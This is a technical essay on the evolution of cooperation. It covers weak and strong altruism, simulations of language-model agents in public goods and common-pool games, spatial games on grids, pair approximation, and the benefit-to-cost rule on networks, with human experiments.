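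Biologists know this result as the difference between weak and strong altruism, which Smith (2020) reviews in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*. Both kinds of altruist earn less than the selfish members of their group. A weak altruist still earns more than it would by being selfish, and its behaviour can spread in random groups. Strong altruism lowers the altruist's own earnings, so it can spread only with assortment. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* applies the same distinction to temporary groups that re-form every generation, like the groups here.

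*Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) shows that, under weak selection, contributions spread when BR is larger than C. B is the total benefit to the others, R measures assortment, from 0 for random groups to 1 when contributors meet only each other, and C is the contributor's net cost. With a multiplier of 2, R would have to exceed 1/3 in groups of four and 0.49 in groups of 64.

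The term "group selection" may be confusing here. *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction* (2016) cites Maynard Smith's requirement that groups reproduce, for instance by splitting, and go extinct. The simulated groups do neither, since they dissolve after each game and only individual users copy one another. The Price equation still applies to them, but it gives no reason to expect cooperation to survive in the one-round public goods game.

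### Why the common pool is different

In the common-pool game the explanation works much better. An overuser takes twice as much as a restrained agent, so overuse pays unless it cuts the average stock by more than half. One agent can do that much damage in a group of four. If everyone always restrains or always overuses, the fourth agent's average payoff over 20 rounds is:

| Overusers among the other three | If it restrains | If it overuses |
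|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.31 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

When one other agent overuses the stock, restraint is weak altruism, because the restrained agent earns less than the overuser but nearly twice what it would earn by overusing the stock too. For random groups of four, the replicator equation with these payoffs leads to a stable mix of about 84% restrained agents if their share starts above roughly 15%. That mix would give about three quarters of the attainable welfare, even though no agent reacts to the others. In a group of 64, one more overuser reduces the average stock only slightly, so an agent always earns more by overusing it.

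The February version fits this calculation. Groups of four in the common-pool game were the only condition in which a Collective attitude usually won. Gemini's Collective strategies were the most common at the end of 91 of the 100 runs. The researchers proposed group selection to explain this result.

### Conditional strategies in the public goods game

Agents that always contribute can't explain the 65% welfare in the public goods game, so it probably results from how the strategies react over 20 rounds. *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) compares the move from a single public goods game to a repeated one with the move from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma to tit-for-tat.

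A strict reciprocator contributes in the first round and continues only while everyone else does. Over 20 rounds, four reciprocators playing together earn 40 each, while a defector grouped with three reciprocators earns 21.5. If the other three include a defector, a reciprocator earns only half a unit less than it would by defecting throughout. In random groups of four, reciprocators therefore do better than defectors once they make up about 30% of the population. In groups of 64, the threshold rises to about 95% because cooperation continues only if all 63 partners are reciprocators.

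A more forgiving reciprocator would tolerate a few defectors in a large group, but defectors could then exploit it. *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2016) studies this trade-off for repeated public goods games in finite populations. It calculates the chance that a randomly chosen cooperative strategy can resist every non-cooperative mutant. This chance falls as groups grow, because punishment has less effect, and rises with longer memories, especially in small groups.

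The models' Collective strategies are much more forgiving than strict reciprocation. GPT's typical strategy keeps contributing as long as at least half the group does, counting itself. Gemini's and Claude's count only the other agents, and in a group of four they are sure to continue only if at least two of the other three contributed. An unconditional defector grouped with three of these agents would earn 2.5 per round, compared with 2 for contributing, so these strategies would do badly against such defectors even in small groups.

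They survive partly because many Selfish agents also contribute. In a second set of runs, with 16 games per generation instead of four, 40% of users in groups of four had Collective agents, but agents contributed in 63% of moves. The Selfish agents must therefore have contributed in at least 38% of their moves, even if the Collective agents always contributed. In groups of 64, 10% of users had Collective agents and only 4% of moves were contributions, so Collective agents contributed in at most 40% of their moves.

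Variance between groups still matters here, because many strategies respond to whether about half the group contributes. If 40% of users are Collective, about 52% of random groups of four have the two Collective members needed to reach that level in the first round, but only about 7% of groups of 64 have the 32 needed. Small groups are therefore more likely to start cooperating, and Selfish agents may then find it worthwhile to contribute.

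The February version suggests that variance isn't enough without Selfish strategies that respond in this way. Its groups of four were just as random, but welfare in the public goods game reached only 20%, compared with 12% in groups of 64. Claude's Exploitative strategies, which the researchers describe as defecting consistently, won all 100 runs at both sizes. The prompts, models and copying rule all changed between versions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the strategies.

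Playing 16 games per generation instead of four changed welfare by at most two percentage points in any condition, so the results probably don't depend on a few agents being lucky in all their groups. This doesn't distinguish selection between groups from conditional cooperation, because neither needs a small number of games. A better test would replace each strategy with one that contributes equally often but ignores what the others do. If conditional strategies are responsible, welfare in the public goods game should then collapse in groups of four as well.

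The two mechanisms can also work together. Zhang and Perc (2016), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection*, simulated public goods games in groups that sometimes fought each other. The strategy that came to dominate was hard to exploit within its group but contributed fully alongside others of its kind, which helped its group win conflicts.

### Stronger and weaker selection

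The researchers repeated the simulations with β at 0.25 and 4. A user copies a peer that earns one point more 56% of the time at β = 0.25 and 98% of the time at β = 4. The middle figures for the Collective share come from the runs with 16 games per generation:

| Game and group size | Welfare at β = 0.25, 1, 4 | Collective share at β = 0.25, 1, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 71%, 65%, 49% | 53%, 40%, 18% |
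| Collective risk, 4 | 67%, 57%, 56% | 26%, 19%, 24% |
| Common pool, 4 | 83%, 91%, 94% | 61%, 54%, 12% |
| Public goods, 64 | 19%, 4%, 1% | 23%, 10%, 4% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 26%, 23%, 24% | 24%, 9%, 3% |
| Common pool, 64 | 24%, 15%, 8% | 36%, 20%, 6% |

Small groups did better at every selection intensity. Stronger selection generally left fewer Collective agents, but this didn't always reduce welfare. The highest welfare in the table, 94% in the common-pool game, occurred in populations where 87% of users had Gemini's Selfish strategies, which maintain the stock in groups of four even without Collective agents. The number of users who ask for a selfish agent would therefore be a poor predictor of whether a shared resource will last.

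In groups of 64, stronger selection mostly favoured GPT-5.4 Mini's Selfish strategies. At β = 4, they made up 86% of the population in the public goods game and 93% in the collective-risk game. A typical Selfish strategy contributes only after at least half of the others have contributed for two rounds, which almost never happens in such a population.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues regard their results as an indication of risks rather than a precise forecast. Users in their model can see what others earn and can switch freely, whereas real customers have switching costs and brand loyalties. The games have only two actions and fixed payoffs. Agents also know when the game will end, which encourages those with Selfish strategies to defect in the last round.

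The ban on communication may matter most in the collective-risk game, where the best outcome requires half the group to contribute and the other half not to. GPT-5 Mini's rotas were a sensible way to divide the work, but the agents had no way to agree on one.

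## Cooperators and defectors on a grid

When groups form at random and dissolve after every game, cooperators are exposed to any defectors they meet. On a grid, each agent plays with the same few neighbours throughout and copies only them, so cooperators tend to have other cooperators as neighbours. This clustering doesn't require agents to remember anything or recognise each other. Researchers disagreed for years about how much cooperation it can sustain, largely because they used different copying rules.

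### Clusters in a one-shot dilemma

Martin Nowak and Robert May started the debate in 1992 with a model in which each agent always cooperates or always defects. An agent plays one round with each of the eight agents around it and one with itself. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector gets T from a cooperator, and every other payoff is 0. All agents then simultaneously adopt the strategy of the highest earner among themselves and their neighbours.

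T lies between 1 and 2. Under random mixing, with a share x of cooperators, a cooperator earns x per game and a defector Tx, so the replicator equation predicts that cooperators disappear. The dilemma is mild, though, because a cooperator who meets a defector earns no less than a defector who meets one. Roca and colleagues point out that this puts the game next to the boundary with the snowdrift game.

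On the grid, what matters is who earns most where cooperators and defectors meet:

| Agent | Total payoff | With T = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator surrounded by cooperators | 9 | 9 |
| Cooperator on a straight boundary | 6 | 6 |
| Defector on a straight boundary | 3T | 5.7 |
| Defector at the corner of a block of defectors | 5T | 9.5 |

When T is below 2, a defector on a straight boundary has a cooperating neighbor that earns 6, more than any nearby defector, so it switches and the cooperators gain ground. A defector at a corner touches five cooperators. If T is above 1.8, it earns more than a cooperator surrounded by other cooperators, and all five switch to defection. In EvoLudo, a collection of online simulations by Christoph Hauert, clusters of cooperators likewise expand along straight edges and lose ground at corners and along ragged edges.

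When T is between 1.8 and 2, both movements continue and neither strategy can eliminate the other. Nowak and May found that in this range cooperators made up about 32% of the population in the long run, almost regardless of the starting mix.

### One agent at a time

In real populations, agents rarely all change strategy at once. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, reran Nowak and May's model on a 99 by 99 grid of agents, starting with a single defector in the middle. When all agents updated simultaneously (synchronous updating), they got the same shifting, symmetrical patterns as Nowak and May. When at most one agent updated at a time (asynchronous updating), every agent was defecting within about a hundred generations. They report that asynchronous updating leads to the same outcome from any starting arrangement with at least one defector.

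The boundary payoffs suggest why. Suppose T is 1.9 and a single defector on a straight boundary switches to cooperation. The defectors on either side of it now touch four cooperators instead of three, so they each earn 7.6. Its highest-earning cooperating neighbour earns 7, so it switches back at its next update. Cooperators can advance only if the whole row switches together. Defectors at corners don't need this coordination, so they keep spreading. If T is below 1.75, a cooperator that advances alone can hold its position, because its defecting neighbours then earn less than 7.

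More cooperation survived when agents updated one at a time but judged each other by old scores, and longer delays preserved more of it. Owners who copy each other based on last quarter's results might therefore sustain more cooperation than owners who react at once, at least in a game like this one.

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that their essential results also held in continuous time. They added that the results held when agents were placed at random positions in two or three dimensions, and when the highest local earner was more likely to be copied but not certain to be.

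A much larger test later supported part of each side's case. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated 10,000 agents in 1,681 different games, with 100 runs of each. When agents copied their best neighbour, the timing of updates made an important difference only in a small set of games with high temptation. At lower temptations, cooperation doesn't require all agents to update at once. But Huberman and Glance had chosen one of the high-temptation games, so they were right about their own case, and the 32% figure doesn't apply generally. The claim that chance in copying does little harm has held up less well.

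### A grid can also reduce cooperation

In 2004, Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli found that a grid often lowers cooperation in the snowdrift game. This was surprising because the snowdrift game favors cooperators more than the prisoner's dilemma does, and the replicator equation predicts that some of them survive even without a grid.

In their games, each player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets 2 − T. The replicator equation predicts that the share of cooperators will be 2 − T. Dividing the snowdrift payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 3 gives one of these games, with T = 5/3 and a predicted share of one third.

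Hauert and Doebeli used the replicator rule, under which an agent copies a random neighbour with a higher payoff, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Roca and colleagues report that with this rule and eight neighbours, the grid raises cooperation when T is below about 1.15 and lowers it above that. In an EvoLudo example of a variant where each agent has its own probability of cooperating, the grid sustains roughly 10% cooperation, compared with 30% under random mixing. The timing of updates does matter in that variant, since asynchronous updating makes the grid favourable to cooperation again.

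Hauert and Doebeli proposed that cooperators in the snowdrift game form thin filaments and can't build the compact clusters that protect them in the prisoner's dilemma. Roca and colleagues doubt that this explains the disagreement with Nowak and May, because the payoffs change smoothly from one game to the other and give no reason for cluster behaviour to change abruptly at the boundary. The two studies also used different copying rules. When Roca and colleagues used the same rule for both games, the grid affected both similarly, increasing cooperation at low T and reducing it at high T. Copying the best neighbour only raised the value of T at which the effect reversed, to about 1.7.

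### Pair approximation

Pair approximation, the simplest correction for structure, tracks which strategies are next to each other as well as the overall share of cooperators, x. Let $q_C$ be the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours and $q_D$ their share among a defector's neighbours. Every link between a cooperator and a defector has one end of each kind, so

$$x(1-q_C)=(1-x)\,q_D.$$

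x and $q_C$ therefore determine $q_D$. To keep the calculation manageable, we assume that the strategies of an agent's neighbours are independent of each other given the agent's own strategy.

Suppose everyone has k neighbours and selection is weak, so that copying is nearly random. When a defector copies a cooperating neighbour, it creates one link between cooperators with the neighbour it copied and, on average, $(k-1)q_D$ more with its other neighbours. When a cooperator copies a defecting neighbour, it destroys $(k-1)q_C$ such links. The two kinds of switch are about equally common, so the amount of clustering settles where gains equal losses:

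$$q_C-q_D=\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

With eight neighbours, cooperators and defectors differ by 1/7 in the share of their neighbours who cooperate. In the snowdrift game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the replicator equation predicts no change when one-third of players cooperate. At that level, on average, 3/7 of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with 2/7 of a defector's. Over eight games, the average cooperator earns 14.9 and the average defector 11.4, so one might expect cooperation to rise.

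Under pairwise comparison, cooperation falls because strategies change only where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, and those agents are not typical of the population. The cooperator in such a pair gets 1 from the defector and 13 from its other seven neighbours, which are on average three cooperators and four defectors, for a total of 14. The defector gets 5 from the cooperator and 10 from the two cooperators among its other seven neighbours, for a total of 15. Cooperation declines until the two totals are equal, which happens when cooperators make up 5/18 of the population, or 28%.

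Assortment raises cooperators' average payoff, but the outcome depends on payoffs at the boundary between cooperators and defectors. *More Spatial Games*, which Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May also published in 1994, reports a more extreme case, in which the strategy with the higher average payoff steadily declines toward extinction.

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak turned this correction into a simple recipe for weak selection on random networks where everyone has k neighbours. One uses the ordinary replicator equation but adds a term Δ to the exploited cooperator's payoff and subtracts it from the temptation. With mutual cooperation scaled to 1 and mutual defection to 0, Roca and colleagues give the term for pairwise comparison as

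$$\Delta=\frac{S-(T-1)}{k-2}.$$

In every prisoner's dilemma, S is below 0 and T is above 1, so Δ is negative and defection still takes over. Under this rule, structure alone therefore does not promote cooperation in one-shot games.

Other copying rules have different values of Δ. Under death–birth updating, a random agent gives up its strategy and adopts a neighbour's with a probability that depends on the neighbour's payoff. The predicted share of cooperators in the snowdrift example is then 44% instead of 28%. If the agent can also keep its own strategy, with a probability proportional to its own payoff, the share is 48%. The game and the number of neighbours are the same in all three cases. Random mixing gives 33%.

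*Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) compares death–birth updating with birth–death updating, in which an agent is first chosen to reproduce and its copy then replaces a neighbour. Under birth–death updating, a cooperator competes with a neighbouring defector whose payoff it has just raised. Under death–birth updating, a cooperator and a defector compete for the vacated place between them and usually aren't neighbours, so the cooperator hasn't helped its rival. This difference also underlies the benefit-to-cost rule for cooperation on networks.

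### Where counting pairs isn't enough

Pair approximation ignores triangles, in which two neighbours of an agent are also neighbours of each other. On a grid where each agent has eight neighbours, 43% of the pairs among those neighbours are linked this way, so the neighbours are far from independent. An agent that has just joined a cluster of cooperators is therefore likely to touch several of its members, not only the one it copied.

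Roca and colleagues compared grids with random networks in which agents have equally many neighbours. With four neighbours per agent, the grid has no triangles (three agents who are all neighbours of one another), and the two kinds of network gave similar results. With six or eight neighbours, the results differed. Under the replicator rule, adding neighbours weakened the effect of a random network, as pair approximation predicts, but strengthened the effect of a grid. The triangles seem to be responsible. Rewiring about 1% of a grid's links shortens the paths across it but leaves most of its triangles intact, and this hardly changed the outcomes.

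The formula for Δ is also inaccurate when selection is strong. For Hauert and Doebeli's games, it predicts a crossover from more to less cooperation at T = 1.5, whatever the number of neighbours. In simulations on grids with eight neighbours, the crossover occurs at about T = 1.15 under the replicator rule and T = 1.7 when agents copy their best neighbour.

Pair approximation works especially poorly when agents copy their best neighbour, because one small cluster can determine the outcome for the whole population. With eight neighbours and no game against oneself, a straight boundary of cooperators advances if T − S is below 5/3. Under that condition, a two-by-three block of cooperators is large enough to grow. A large random population almost certainly contains such a block, even if cooperators are fairly rare, but an average over pairs can't represent it. Roca and colleagues therefore consider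 pair approximation better suited to rules with some randomness, where no single shape is decisive and the starting share of cooperators matters more.

### The copying rule and the game

Early work suggested that a grid's benefits were fairly general. Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, concluded that space often promotes cooperation, including in a small but important range of prisoner's dilemmas. Roca and colleagues object that he stopped his simulations after 48 steps on a grid of 51 by 51, when well over 1,000 are needed to reach a steady state. Their own results for a grid with eight neighbours are roughly as follows. "Coordination" means games in which each strategy does best against itself:

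| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the best neighbour | Clearly more cooperation | More, except at high T | Almost full cooperation |
| Replicator rule | Hardly any change | Less | Much more |
| Moran rule applied to neighbours | Hardly any change | Little change | Somewhat more |

The famous result in the prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on agents always copying their most successful neighbour. This is quite a demanding assumption for companies and their agents. An owner would have to know what all its trading partners earn and copy the highest earner even when that partner is only slightly ahead. If the owner looks at only one partner and sometimes copies it, the grid barely increases cooperation in one-shot games.

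Weaker selection also shrinks the effect of the grid. Under the Fermi rule, results on the grid moved towards those of a well-mixed population as Roca and colleagues lowered the selection strength β from 10 to 0.1. They also found that structure had almost no effect, except in coordination games, when agents worked out the best reply to their neighbours instead of copying anyone. In coordination games, a grid favoured cooperation if fewer than half the agents cooperated at the start and hindered it if more than half did.

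A little randomness can help cooperation, however. In *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), agents copy their best neighbour most of the time and follow the replicator rule otherwise. This mixture can sustain more cooperation than always copying the best neighbour, because the two rules work at different speeds at the edges of clusters. One can't predict the mixture's effect by averaging the results of the two rules.

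The benefit in coordination games is much more robust, and it applies to reciprocity. Tit-for-tat against always-defect over ten rounds is a coordination game, and under random mixing tit-for-tat spreads only if it starts above about 6% of the population. A lone tit-for-tat agent also does badly on a grid with eight neighbours, earning 72 while each defector next to it earns 84. But two neighbouring tit-for-tat agents each earn 30 from the other and 9 from each of seven defectors, or 93 in total. This is more than the defectors next to them earn, which is 88 for one that touches both and 84 for one that touches only one.

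The pair so out-earns every agent around it that, if agents copy their best neighbour, tit-for-tat spreads from the pair until it fills the grid. Chance matters more under other copying rules, but the payoffs still favour the pair. Placing 100 tit-for-tat agents at random among 10,000 would produce about four neighbouring pairs, whereas under the replicator equation the strategy needs nearly 600 agents to spread. For the trading companies, fixed partners would probably help reciprocity get started more than they would protect agents that cooperate unconditionally.

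### Movement and waves

Another way to add space is to let the shares in the replicator equation vary from place to place and let agents move. In *Pattern Formation, Social Forces, and Diffusion Instability in Games with Success-Driven Motion*, Helbing (2009) finds that random movement stabilises universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma because it breaks up local concentrations of cooperators. If agents instead move towards places where they expect higher payoffs, small differences in density can grow into clusters, which may help cooperators survive.

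Finite numbers change these spatial equations in an unexpected way. Griffin, Mummah and deForest (2020), in *A Finite Population Destroys a Traveling Wave in Spatial Replicator Dynamics*, study agents spread along a line. With position y, local population size M and rate of random movement D, their equation for the share of strategy i is

$$\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial t}=x_i(\pi_i-\bar\pi)+D\left(\frac{\partial^2 x_i}{\partial y^2}+\frac{2}{M}\frac{\partial M}{\partial y}\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial y}\right).$$

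The second derivative describes movement that evens out differences between places. The last term, which appears only in the finite version, arises because more agents arrive from crowded places than from sparse ones, and they bring their strategies with them.

Griffin and colleagues apply both versions to rock-paper-scissors, with payoffs of 1 + a for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If a is between −2 and 0, the infinite version allows waves of rock, paper and scissors to travel along the line without shrinking. Their speed is

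$$(2+a)\sqrt{\frac{D}{-2a}}.$$

With a = −1/2, this is the earlier game in which a loss subtracts twice as much as a win adds, with all payoffs halved. With D = 1, its waves would travel at a speed of 1.5. In the finite version these waves disappear, and in numerical runs the population seems to settle into stationary patterns.

The waves disappear because the density of agents can vary. Chance plays no part, since both equations are deterministic. When a is negative, the average payoff is below zero wherever strategies mix, so these places lose agents and the population becomes uneven. The extra term then matters. It depends only on the relative slope of M, so making the population 1,000 times larger everywhere would leave it unchanged, and even a very large population could lose the waves. Testing whether drift also destroys them would require simulating individual agents.

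## Networks: the benefit-to-cost rule and its tests with people and language models

On a grid, one-shot cooperators gained hardly anything when each agent compared itself with a single neighbour. They do better under death–birth updating, where a random agent gives up its strategy and its neighbours compete to supply the replacement. For this rule, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that selection favours cooperation if

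$$\frac{b}{c}>k,$$

where k is the number of neighbours each agent has. With four neighbours, help must be worth more than four times what it costs. The result assumes weak selection and a population much larger than k. Experiments disagree about whether it describes people.

### Where the rule comes from

Unconditional cooperators and defectors play one round of the donation game with each neighbour, so a cooperator pays kc in total.

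The easiest case is a ring, where k = 2. The cooperators descended from a single cooperator always form one unbroken block, so the outcome depends on what happens at its two ends. When an agent at the boundary gives up its strategy, one of its neighbours is a cooperator and the other is a defector:

| Agent that gives up its strategy | Cooperating neighbour earns | Defecting neighbour earns | Difference |
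|---|---|---|---|
| Last cooperator in the block | 2b − 2c | b | b − 2c |
| First defector outside it | b − 2c | 0 | b − 2c |

In both cases, the cooperator is more likely to fill the place if b is more than 2c.

With more neighbours, the block breaks into pieces and an exact calculation becomes impractical, so Ohtsuki and colleagues use pair approximation. When a cooperator and a defector compete for the same place, that place contributes equally to both payoffs, so one can ignore it and compare their other k − 1 neighbours. The share of cooperators among those neighbours is 1/(k − 1) higher for the cooperator, which amounts to one extra cooperating neighbour. The cooperator therefore receives an extra b and pays kc.

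Ohtsuki and colleagues also derive the chance of taking over. For the donation game with three or more neighbours, their formula reduces to

$$\phi(x)\approx x+\frac{\beta N}{2}\,x(1-x)(b-kc),$$

where x is the starting share of cooperators and β is the selection intensity. Take 500 agents with four neighbours each, b = 6, c = 1 and β = 0.001. A lone cooperator takes over about 0.3% of the time, compared with a neutral 0.2%. If half the agents cooperate at the start, cooperation takes over about 62% of the time, compared with a neutral 50%.

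Simulations of 100 and 500 agents tested the rule on rings, grids and three kinds of random network, with a million runs for each setting. A benefit-to-cost ratio above k was necessary for selection to favour cooperation, but not always sufficient. The rule was least accurate when agents had ten neighbours on average and some had many more than others.

### Why other copying rules remove the effect

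If the agent can also keep its own strategy, with a probability proportional to its own payoff, the threshold rises to k + 2. Defectors at the boundary are less likely to switch because they earn more than the cooperators next to them.

Under birth–death updating, where a high earner spreads its strategy to a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation. On the ring, a cooperator and a defector at the boundary between their clusters each have one cooperating neighbour, so the cooperator earns b − 2c and the defector earns b. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, show that this result holds for any starting arrangement on networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours.

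Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, find it troubling that the result depends on whether birth or death comes first, since natural populations follow no strict order. They propose a model that mixes the two. However, *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* shows that the order isn't what matters. It compares four rules on networks where every agent's links have the same total weight:

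| First step | Second step | Does the network help cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| A random agent gives up its strategy | It copies a neighbour, favouring high earners | Yes, if b/c is high enough |
| A random agent spreads its strategy | It replaces a neighbour's, favouring low earners | Yes, under the same condition |
| An agent gives up its strategy, more often a low earner | It copies a random neighbour | No |
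| An agent spreads its strategy, more often a high earner | It replaces a random neighbour's | No |

The network helps cooperation only if payoffs affect the second step, where the choice is among neighbours. If payoffs affect only the first step, agents compete with the whole population, and the condition for cooperation to succeed is the same as in a well-mixed population.

For the trading companies, the reason for switching therefore matters. An owner who reviews its agent on a fixed schedule and then favours its most successful partner's set-up follows the first rule. An owner who switches because its agent is earning too little, and then copies whichever partner comes to mind, follows the third. Real owners probably do some of both, which would weaken the effect of the network.

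### Small populations

Taylor, Day and Wild (2007), in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph*, derived a version of the rule for any population size. It applies to networks that look the same from every pair of positions, such as rings. Under death–birth updating, selection favours cooperation if

$$\frac{b}{c}>\frac{N-2}{N/k-2}.$$

This gives the following thresholds:

| Agents | 2 neighbours | 4 neighbours | 8 neighbours |
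|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.5 | 10 | Never |
| 50 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.1 |

With four neighbours, the required benefit-to-cost ratio is about 4.6 among 50 agents and 10 among 12. The ratio is higher in a small population because the agents a cooperator helps make up more of its competition. If every agent is linked to at least half the population, the denominator is zero or negative and no benefit is large enough for selection to favour cooperation. If everyone meets everyone, k is N − 1 and the denominator is negative, so selection opposes unconditional cooperation at every population size.

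The correction also explains some of the shortfall in the earlier simulations. With ten neighbours, the threshold is 12.3 for 100 agents and 10.4 for 500. Taylor and colleagues simulated networks with three neighbours and 6 to 20 agents, and the formula predicted the results well even though the cost of cooperating was no longer tiny.

Their general condition also separates the agents that play together from the agents that copy each other:

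$$b\,(Nd-2)>c\,(N-2).$$

Here d is the probability that a given partner of an agent is the next to copy it, averaged over the agent's partners. If agents copy only their k trading partners, d is 1/k, which gives the earlier formula. If they trade with four fixed partners but copy anyone in the market, d is 1/(N − 1), and the result is the same as in a well-mixed population.

Fixed trading partners therefore help unconditional cooperators only if owners also copy the agents they trade with. Companies may be more likely to copy competitors than suppliers or customers, and if they never copy their trading partners, d is zero and cooperation can't be favoured.

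### Networks of any shape

Real networks are rarely so regular. In *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016) found an exact weak-selection threshold for networks of any shape, including those where some links are stronger than others.

The method traces strategies back to the agents they came from. Pick an agent and take n random steps along the network's links to reach another. Without payoff differences, let $t_n$ be the average time one has to go back before the two agents' strategies have a common source. The longer this time, the less likely the two are to share a strategy. Under death–birth updating, selection favours cooperation if b/c exceeds

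$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^*=\frac{t_2}{t_3-t_1},$$

provided that $t_3$ is larger than $t_1$. A cooperator competes for vacancies with agents two steps away. Its own neighbours are one step away, while those rivals' neighbours are three steps away. Cooperation does well if the cooperator's neighbours are much more likely to share its strategy than its rivals' neighbours are.

On the regular networks that Taylor and colleagues studied, the three times are N − 1, N − 2 and N − 3 + N/k, and the formula reduces to theirs. For 50 agents with four neighbours each, the times are 49, 48 and 59.5, so the formula again gives 48/10.5, or about 4.6.

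Allen and colleagues find that strong ties between pairs of agents help cooperation most. In a large population where everyone has ten equally important partners, the benefit-to-cost threshold for cooperation is 10. If the agents instead pair up, each having half its interactions with the same one of its ten partners, their formula gives a threshold of 3.6. Strong enough ties can help even when every agent interacts with every other. Among 100 agents who each have half their interactions with one partner and spread the rest evenly, the threshold is 4.2. These figures assume that agents also copy their main partner more often than the others.

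In a star, where one central agent deals with many others that have no links to each other, $t_3$ equals $t_1$ and no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough to favour cooperation. A system with one coordinating agent and many subordinate ones has this shape. Small changes to the network can make the threshold finite. Joining the centres of two large stars lowers it to 2.5, and linking the outer agents of one star in pairs lowers it to 8.

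Allen and colleagues also computed the threshold for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. Selection could favour cooperation in 71% of them, and in all of these the threshold was above the average number of neighbours. Using that average as k in the simple rule therefore usually underestimates the threshold. It can occasionally overestimate it, since a network of many large stars with all their centres linked has a threshold of 1.5 and an average of two neighbours. Two networks in which agents have the same numbers of neighbours can also have different thresholds.

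A network with a lower threshold isn't necessarily better for cooperation. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) points out that networks can also differ in how much the chance of a takeover rises once b/c is above the threshold.

### Hubs and total earnings

In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported that cooperation does especially well on scale-free networks, in which most agents have few neighbours and a few hubs have very many. The usual explanation is that hubs play more games and so earn more in total, which leads their neighbours to copy them. Neighbours who copy a cooperating hub raise its earnings further, while those who copy a defecting hub lower its earnings.

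This depends on agents comparing total payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperating hub with 20 neighbours, half of them cooperators, earns 30. A defector whose only neighbours are that hub and another defector earns 6. But the hub averages 1.5 per game and the defector averages 3, so an owner comparing averages would prefer to copy the defector.

*Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* finds that the benefit of hubs holds when the cost of taking part in a game is low but disappears when it is high. In the example, a participation cost of 2 per game reduces the hub's total to −10 and the defector's to 2. A uniform cost per game doesn't change who earns more in a well-mixed population, but it can here because hubs play more games. If the computing time for each negotiation counts as a participation cost, a hub's advantage could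 disappear in the same way.

### The usual payoffs and reciprocity

For a prisoner's dilemma that isn't a donation game, Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, use a general form of the rule:

$$\frac{T+R-P-S}{T+P-R-S}>k.$$

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the left side is 7/3, so one-shot cooperation is favoured on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but not on any large network where everyone has three or more.

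Reciprocity needs much less help. Putting the payoffs of tit-for-tat and always-defect into the general formula from Ohtsuki and colleagues gives the average number of rounds above which a lone tit-for-tat agent beats the neutral benchmark in a large population:

$$n>\frac{6k^2-6k+3}{2(k+1)^2}.$$

Matches need to last more than 1.5 rounds on average with four neighbours, and more than 2.1 with eight. As the number of neighbours grows, the requirement approaches the three rounds required under the one-third rule.

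### Experiments with people

Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) ran one of the largest experiments, described in *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*. They placed 625 people on a 25 by 25 grid with four neighbours each, and another 604 on a network where the number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 16. In each round, players chose one action that applied to all their neighbours. Cooperation started at about 60% on both networks and fell to about 35%, according to *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016). The presence of hubs, players with many neighbours, made no visible difference to cooperation.

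This game is equivalent to one with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 5.67 under the general form of the rule. That ratio is above the average number of neighbours on both networks, so selection should have favoured cooperation, at least on the grid, where the simple rule applies directly.

Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments had failed to find a benefit because they didn't meet the condition. They list six experiments with benefit-to-cost ratios between 2 and 5.67, all at or below the number of neighbours. Small groups would make the condition harder to meet. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, analysed 400 players in 25 groups of 16, some on fixed grids and others on grids that changed after every interaction. With four neighbours per player, the finite-size rule would require a ratio above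 7 in groups of that size.

Rand and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with players arranged on a ring:

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 109 students | 1,163 |
| Average players per session | 8.4 | 24.2 |
| Rounds | 50 | 15 |
| Ratio b/c | 6 | 2, 4 or 6 |
| Neighbours | 2 | 2, 4 or 6 |
| Comparison | Positions reshuffled every round | Reshuffled controls where b/c > k |

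In the laboratory, cooperation did not decline significantly when neighbours stayed the same, but it fell when players changed positions. Online, cooperation levelled off in the second half of the game if b/c was above k and kept declining otherwise. Cooperators clustered only when b/c was above k, and in those games defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

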